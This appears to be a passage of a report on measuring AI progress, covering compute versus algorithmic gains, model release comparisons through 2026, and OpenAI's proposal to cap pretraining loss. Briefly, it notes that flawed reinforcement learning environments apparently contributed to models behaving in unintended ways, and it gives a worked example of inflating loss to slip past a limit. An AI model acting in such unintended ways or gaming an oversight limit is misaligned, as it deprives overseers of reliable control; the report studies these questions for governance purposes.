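
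This affects forecasts that multiply growth in compute by a fixed rate of algorithmic progress. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that methods improved efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 given the actual growth in compute, doubling it every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, or a doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it comes from the transformer. If progress still works this way, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured gains from methods.

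This may not hold for every kind of improvement. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's overview, points out that models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho argues that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do. Ho's personal best guess, including post-training, is that better methods reduce the compute needed by about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

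### Finding better methods also takes compute

Algorithmic progress also requires compute. Cunningham and colleagues' model, like Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of time horizons, includes experimental compute as a separate input, and a shortage of it can limit how many improvements human researchers and AI systems find. The studies above omit this compute because they record only each model's final training run.

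Small experiments can't always substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Epoch AI. Conversely, a method that would save a great deal of compute in a full-sized run may save so little in a small test that it is hard to distinguish from noise or careful tuning. Larger experiments make such methods easier to recognise.

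Cheaper or faster chips can improve methods as well as enlarge training runs. If a developer uses a tenfold gain in computing power to run ten times as many experiments and finds a training method that needs half the compute for the same performance, its next model can be better without using more training compute. A statistical study would attribute that gain entirely to better methods, although the developer might not have found the method without the added computing power.

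## What released models show when size and compute diverge

Statistical studies pool many models, and a few wrong compute estimates can change their results. Individual releases provide a separate check. Since 2025, developers have sometimes increased pretraining compute far more than post-training compute, or the reverse, and anyone could compare the resulting models. Companies always change more than one thing between releases, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments.

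The table lists the main cases with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Most scores since 2025 are uncertain by two or three points in either direction.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
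| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | very likely more than GPT-5 | 138 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | probably under 10²⁵ | 146 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | unknown | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 169 |

The compute figure for Astra is the New York Times' estimate, and the others come from Epoch AI. For some models, such as Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. The table leaves those models out because their estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores.

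### GPT-4.5: much more pretraining

OpenAI scaled up pretraining for GPT-4.5 but did not give it the training that taught o1 to reason at length before answering. Among models without such training, it had the highest score yet on Epoch AI's index, nearly 9 points above GPT-4o from the previous May. The extra pretraining probably contributed to that gain, although data and methods will have changed too.

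But reasoning models already did better than GPT-4.5. o1 had scored 5 points more two months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 4 points more, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took less than twice as much compute as GPT-4's.

Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that OpenAI saw this as "a big disaster". Yet GPT-4.5 is 3 points ahead of that Claude model on the general index. More pretraining can evidently raise a model's average ability while leaving it behind a smaller model on one valuable task. GPT-4.5 was probably also slow and expensive to run on the hardware of the time.

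### GPT-5: a higher score from less training compute

GPT-5 came out a little over five months later and scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. That is around three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas a new generation would have used a hundred times as much under the old convention.

Epoch AI attributes the result to post-training on a smaller model. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and far cheaper. Suppose, in Epoch's example, that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training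 would give the same overall performance for about a ninth of the total cost.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks the main reason was lack of time. New post-training methods need many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality tasks, which take time to design and collect. Epoch thinks OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon because Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. It suspects that GPT-4.5 was itself an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

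OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Estimates on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* put GPT-5 at 300 to 900 billion total parameters. These estimates depend on the assumption that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to run on eight-chip Nvidia servers. Nesov guessed that GPT-4.5 has 7.2 trillion parameters.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would reverse the pattern. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would take almost as much additional compute as tripling pretraining compute, so developers could no longer get gains from small additions. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, unless developers ran short of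 good text or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

### Grok 4: the largest known run

xAI's Grok 4 tests the opposite case, a very large training run by a company with less of a reputation for efficient methods. A slide at its launch implied that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, plus about as much compute again for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought the second part might be exaggerated. It took a range from 10% of pretraining compute to 100% and used the geometric mean, which gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. No known training run had been larger.

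Grok 4 scored 147. OpenAI's o3 had reached the same score in April, and GPT-5 passed it a month after Grok 4's release with about an eighth of the compute, by Epoch AI's central estimates. The smaller o4-mini scored within a point of Grok 4. Epoch thinks it has 10 to 30 billion active parameters. Even with 30 billion, it would need over 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so it probably took less than a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute.

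Benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models, and o4-mini could have gained some of its ability from larger models that OpenAI had already trained. Grok 4 did look better than o4-mini on METR's software tasks, with a time horizon of 110 minutes compared with 77, though the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", adding that algorithms are hard whereas money is "costly, but easy". His reading of the comparison between companies is plausible, but the extra compute may still have helped. Nobody knows how a smaller model with xAI's data and methods would have scored.

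Grok 3 and Grok 4 make a cleaner comparison. If the launch slide was accurate, their pretraining was the same, and Musk has said that both have 3 trillion parameters. Epoch's calculation implies that total training compute rose only about 1.4-fold. The index score rose from 139 to 147. The obvious cause is post-training, together with the longer reasoning it makes possible.

### Progress sped up in 2024

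These cases fit a broader acceleration. Epoch AI took the highest index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that two lines meeting at a break on 8 April 2024 fitted the trend better than a single straight line. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year after it, nearly twice as fast.

The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x. The analysis uses just 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI resampled them 2,000 times, the two-line version scored better 90% of the time on one standard statistical test and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve, which would also get steeper over time without any break. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which gives some independent support.

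Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. An update with data to September 2026 fits separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since o1-mini and o1-preview came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

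The estimated break comes five months before the first reasoning models. The method may explain part of this difference, because it fits lines that have to meet. Such lines can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump moves the estimated break earlier. In the updated data, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other line, and if both are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024.

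But progress also sped up among models without long reasoning, which the single figure of 6 points a year hides. Their best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to Claude 3 Opus's 126.5, then rose 11 points in the next year, ending with GPT-4.5 (9 points without GPT-4.5). Reasoning models therefore explain only part of the acceleration. The rest could come from better data, more reinforcement learning in ordinary models or larger pretraining runs, and the index can't distinguish between them. The early scores are also imprecise, with a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 121 to 130, so the flat first year could partly be measurement error.

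### Claude Mythos and Fable: a probable return to larger models

Many observers took Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, as a sign that larger pretrained models were worth building again. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an estimate of about 10 trillion total parameters for Mythos, compared with about 3 trillion for Claude Opus 4. Like the GPT-5 estimate, this one is based on hardware. It assumes that Anthropic designed Mythos for Google's TPU clusters, which have far more linked memory than the Amazon racks it probably used for Opus 4.

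In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic measured the improvement with its own version of Epoch's index. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the trend, within the normal scatter, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*.

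This is what one would expect if Mythos was a bigger model and Opus 4.7 was not, but the measurement is rough. The trend line is based on eight models. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and Anthropic says another reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. Anthropic's estimates of how much progress sped up range from 1.86x to 4.3x, depending on where it placed the break in the trend.

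Anthropic does not mention size in its own explanation of the gains. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, whose details it keeps secret. The interviews were meant to check whether AI assistance had accelerated Anthropic's work, so they don't show whether the gains came from a larger model or a better method. "Human research" could include learning how to train a larger model successfully.

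The lead was bigger in some subjects, such as computer security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend.

The jump is harder to see on the public index. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above Epoch's trend line for reasoning models and less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from April. Its lead over Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which had scored 157.7 less than two weeks earlier, was larger. Opus 5 reached 161.6 in July. If Opus 5 is the smaller model, Fable's advantage from size was mostly gone on this measure after about six weeks.

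Even those two models may not be independent. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested that Anthropic might have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos. If so, Opus 4.7, the smaller model, stayed on the trend partly because of the compute used to train Mythos.

### GPT-6 Astra: more compute for each parameter

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was the company's largest training run when it came out, so it was larger than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI had predicted. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's parameter count. The newsletter Latent Space described Astra as OpenAI's first "lightly looped" model, a design that would make the parameter count harder to interpret.

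An ordinary language model passes each token once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A looped model passes the token through some of the same layers again. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model. It has 22 layers and runs each token through them twice, so every token gets 44 layers' worth of processing. If the whole model is looped, the usual formula becomes

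training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × passes × training tokens

Two passes therefore double the compute without adding parameters. Looping saves memory because the system stores one set of layers instead of two. But it requires as much arithmetic as an ordinary 44-layer model, and as large a cache for each user's conversation.

Extra passes and extra parameters also seem to have different effects. In experiments that Raschka summarises, extra passes barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems. Extra parameters improved both.

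Estimates of how much compute looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a September 2026 study that kept compute per token, total parameters and cache size roughly equal, and found that looping saved 6.8% to 18% of training compute. The lower range is a better guide to what looping adds because the comparison is fairer. A gain of that size would be useful but could not account for a new generation of model.

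How much looping Astra uses is also uncertain. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's written reasoning legible. Raschka considers looping highly likely but unconfirmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A conventional model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4 would also fit that description. Raschka thinks better training data and recipes mainly explain Astra's performance.

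The results were strong but uneven. OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 169 on Epoch's index, beating the previous record of 163. Epoch's trend for reasoning models predicted 165.3 at that date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra was about three months ahead of the trend but within the expected range. The table, from OpenAI's announcement, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model from two months earlier.

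| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (mixed tasks) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Training compute was probably not the only difference, since one score nearly tripled while another stayed flat. OpenAI says that it made "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and that it trained Astra specifically for professional work. Raschka mentions reports that the company bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for the model to use during reinforcement learning, which would help explain its gains in operating ordinary software. Some of the compute may not have gone towards improving test scores.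 PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that a large part of it apparently went into safety and alignment.

One result does point to more than practice on particular tasks. The UK AI Security Institute measured the length of task Astra can do without writing out any reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that cannot write out its reasoning has to rely on the computation inside each pass, so a larger model, or one that loops more, should do better. But better training could have the same effect, and OpenAI has not published a version of Astra without the loops for comparison.

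### Had pretraining stalled?

In the fall of 2024, the press reported that scaling had ended, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 later seemed to confirm it. People disagreed about why developers had stopped making pretraining runs much bigger.

On one reading, companies had only paused the scaling of pretraining because they lacked chips. Josh You calculated that making models a hundred times larger every two years would require ten times more computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. Doing so every three years would still require capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year. Transformer cited an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which left little for a huge training run. Most companies also had no single data center big enough, and splitting a run between sites is less efficient. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't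 dead" but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning had been used up.

The other reading is that better post-training had replaced pretraining as the main source of progress. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat its rivals. GPT-5, o4-mini and the improvement from Grok 3 to Grok 4 also support this view.

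The 2026 releases suggest that the displacement was not permanent. OpenAI did another record training run as soon as it had a cluster of 100,000 new chips, and Anthropic probably built a much larger model. You had not expected another pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If the New York Times' estimate is right, Astra came close to that amount of compute in 2026. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much if they thought larger runs were no longer worth the money.

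The same releases give little evidence that larger training runs brought a new surge. Fable 5 landed almost exactly on the trend set by smaller reasoning models, and Astra fell within the trend's range. The scores would look the same whether pretraining added little or kept the trend going just as the easy gains from post-training ran out, which is roughly what Epoch AI predicted.

When a large model has written training data for a small one, the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used for the large one. Some of the apparent gains in doing more with less compute may therefore come from earlier scaling.

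Comparing two pretrained models of different sizes after identical post-training would settle much of this. OpenAI had the means to do this in 2025, with GPT-4.5 and the methods it developed for GPT-5, but it has never released a version of GPT-4.5 trained to reason.

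## Developers' own loss curves as a measure of power

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which shows how good each one was before post-training. Anthropic replied with its own figures twelve days later. Both companies published these figures as part of an argument about safety. Developers need a way to measure how powerful their models are if they want to agree on limits. OpenAI proposed measuring the loss, which is a result of training, instead of inputs such as parameters, FLOP or chips.

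### From loss to perplexity

Loss and perplexity contain the same information. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of one in two at one point in a text and one in eight at the next. Then

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.125) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

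Loss falls when a developer adds parameters, adds or improves training text, or finds a better pretraining method. It measures the combined effect of these changes, but not the speed of the chips. For example, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach Chinchilla's loss with 30% more training compute. Chinchilla would be more powerful by parameter count and the smaller model by training compute, but they would be equal by loss.

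One weakness of legal thresholds in FLOP is that better methods let a developer build the same model with less compute. A limit on loss would also avoid this problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute for this reason.

### OpenAI's case and its curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text.

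Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives a token the probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂(p) bits. The two tokens in the example would take 1 bit and 3 bits, so better predictions make the file smaller. To keep shrinking the file, a model has to learn more of what makes the text predictable, which can include facts about the world and the logic of computer programs.

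OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The published curve starts with GPT-3.5 and uses internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models are below 0.8, the range in which Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge. At about 0.76, models began solving open problems in mathematics. Used as a compressor, a model at 0.76 would store OpenAI's code in 23% less space than GPT-3.5.

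Most of this improvement is recent. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, as expected from its larger pretraining run. Loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote for METR, fits two connected lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later one.

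The flat stretch of the curve supports the view that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from post-training and longer reasoning, and the steep fall since then suggests that progress in pretraining had only paused. But the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching surge, since GPT-6 Astra scored within the range that the existing trend predicted. Gains from post-training may have slowed just as pretraining improved, or the same drop in loss on OpenAI's code may now bring a smaller gain in general ability than it used to.

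The curve can't show what made the loss fall. Raschka would like the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Astra's run on 100,000 chips can't be the whole explanation, because the loss began improving several models earlier. Raschka suspects that some of the gains come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text.

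### Doubts about the curve's shape

If OpenAI did add more code, that is a problem for the measurement, because the test text is also code. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its set of test code is small.

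The way a model divides text into tokens can also distort the comparison. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the change could have hidden some of the progress made after GPT-4, where the curve looks flat.

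Even an accurate loss curve doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers setting a safety limit based on loss would therefore have to choose a number without knowing what a model just above or below it can do.

### The proposal for common limits

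Pachocki proposes that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. It could then continue to the next limit.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a benchmark score, loss can always fall a little further. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast relied on effective compute, called perplexity a natural metric for AI speed limits.

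### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

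The most important limitation of loss as a measure is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
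| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before o3 because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Such a limit would also barely distinguish between Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The nearly identical losses also suggest that o1's pretrained model was little better than GPT-4o's, at least at predicting code, so most of the 15.5-point gain probably came from post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible. GPT-4.5 is a rough guide to what better pretraining could do without that kind of post-training. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher, although OpenAI will have changed other things too.

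Kaplan also objects that companies could easily manipulate the loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that changes such as a different training set-up could raise the loss without making the model weaker, and that avoiding a limit this way would cost almost nothing.

Suppose a company trained a model to give the correct token a probability of only one in a million at one predictable point in every hundred tokens. Under the formula, each such error would add 13.8 to the total, so the average loss would rise by about 0.14. That increase is as large as the difference between 0.90 and 0.76, yet the model might be just as useful to someone who knew about the trick.

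Kaplan also worries that companies that reached a limit on pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous because it can teach a model to behave in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and graders that a model trains on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

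Kaplan would instead keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period after a company finishes training a new model. He also says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and other companies.

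The additional measures would show the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but they have the same weaknesses as benchmark scores. A company also can't measure a model's final ability until it has paid to train the model, whereas it can use scaling laws to predict the loss in advance.

### Why the companies' losses are not comparable

Each company measures loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code, so the same model could have a loss of 0.8 on one company's code and 0.9 on the other's. Different tokenizers also distort the comparison unless both companies convert their results to loss per character or byte. A lower loss from Anthropic would therefore not mean that its model was better.

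oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. This is safer than comparing the values but still imprecise. If one company's code contains more that no model could predict, the same improvement will have a different effect on its loss.

Developers could all use the same test, but a public test could end up in a model's training text, and a model that has seen the answers will have a misleadingly low loss. Testing on private code avoids this, but outsiders then have to trust each company's measurement of itself. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays on limits, one by Pachocki and a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, mentions an outside verifier. Kaplan's reply does raise the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could, in principle, run every developer's model on the same secret text.

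### How much ability rises at fixed perplexity

Kaplan's examples show that a limit on loss would leave room for progress, but they don't show how much. Vladimir Ivanov estimated the amount in November 2026 using open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so outsiders can measure the pretrained model's loss and compare it with the finished model's ability.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used all the reasoning models that had both a public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and an available pretrained version. DeepSeek V4 Pro was too big for the machine that ran the tests. That left 19 models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences in tokenizers and fitted a formula of the form

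index score = constant + a × loss + b × release date

Here a is the effect of better pretraining, and b is how fast scores rise over time among models with the same loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate for b was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. So a model released a year after another with the same pretraining loss would typically score about 7 points more, which is about a third of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

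The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at a fixed loss, at 6.9 points a year, was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other material, using three datasets of each, all from after the models' training data ended. The three kinds of text gave similar results, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code may not be a serious problem. Results from individual datasets agreed less consistently. Larger changes to the analysis, such as using models from only one company, sometimes moved the estimate a lot, but the margin of error always included 52%.

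Release date stands in for everything besides pretraining loss that changed over time. That includes better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also training on stronger models' answers and on material that resembles the benchmarks. Nineteen models are too few to separate these effects.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models, the main targets of such a limit. Ivanov calls that condition "far from given". Companies that could no longer improve pretraining might spend far more on post-training and progress faster there than open-weight developers have. But progress could also be slower than Ivanov estimates. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a fixed pretrained model approached a ceiling, and frontier developers have no stronger model to learn from.

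Kaplan's figures allow a rough check on closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 10 points more at almost the same loss, a rate of 15 points a year. That is slightly faster than the 13.6 points a year Anthropic's best models had been gaining on the same index. From GPT-4o to o3, the rate was 24 points a year. By this measure, a limit on loss would barely have slowed progress. But Kaplan chose these examples to show the weakness of such a limit, and they come from just after companies learned to train reasoning models. Ivanov's estimate covers a later and longer period, so it is probably a better guide to progress after the first large gains.

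### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic had already used loss in a safety rule three years earlier. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. If a test showed that the model was close to a dangerous level and the necessary protections weren't ready, the company would pause training.

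Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning slightly below the dangerous level of ability, and aimed for a gap equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model just below the warning level could therefore undergo a fourfold increase in effective compute before its next test and still be below the dangerous level.

The policy defined effective compute as roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning methods. Anthropic would estimate it by tracking a model's abilities, using measures such as loss on a test set. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling both parameters and tokens, which takes four times the compute, lowers Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.94. So small differences in loss can determine whether a company has to run its safety tests.

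The trigger was a ratio, so Anthropic only had to compare its new models with its own earlier ones and didn't need a scale that worked for other companies. The trigger required tests, whereas Pachocki's limits would stop a company from going further until its monitoring improved.

Critics questioned the rule when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but Anthropic said that effective compute had increased less than fourfold. One critic thought the threshold was probably too high if such a large improvement fell below it.

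Another critic pointed out that the meaning of effective compute is unclear for models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. The table applies the critic's example to a model like Chinchilla, using the corrected loss formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 |
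| B | 23 billion | 12.6 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.970 |
| C | 210 billion | 4.2 trillion | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.923 |

Suppose a company trains these models in order, using the same methods throughout. If effective compute means FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods, it triples at each step and the company never has to run the tests, even though model C has nine times the compute of model A and a clearly lower loss. If effective compute means the compute that a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss, it barely changes from A to B and then rises almost ninefold from B to C, which triggers the tests. Anthropic's mention of loss suggests the second meaning, but the critics knew of no detailed account of Anthropic's calculation.

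The definition also covered improvements in fine-tuning, which don't show up in pretraining loss. By Kaplan's figures, the loss hardly changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, so a trigger based only on loss would not have required new tests for any of the three models. The policy also required tests every three months, regardless of compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended that interval to six months. In the policy's published history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold gap, and that its methods at the time couldn't predict such gaps with confidence. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, and the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research now refers to doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, which neither compute nor loss measures directly.
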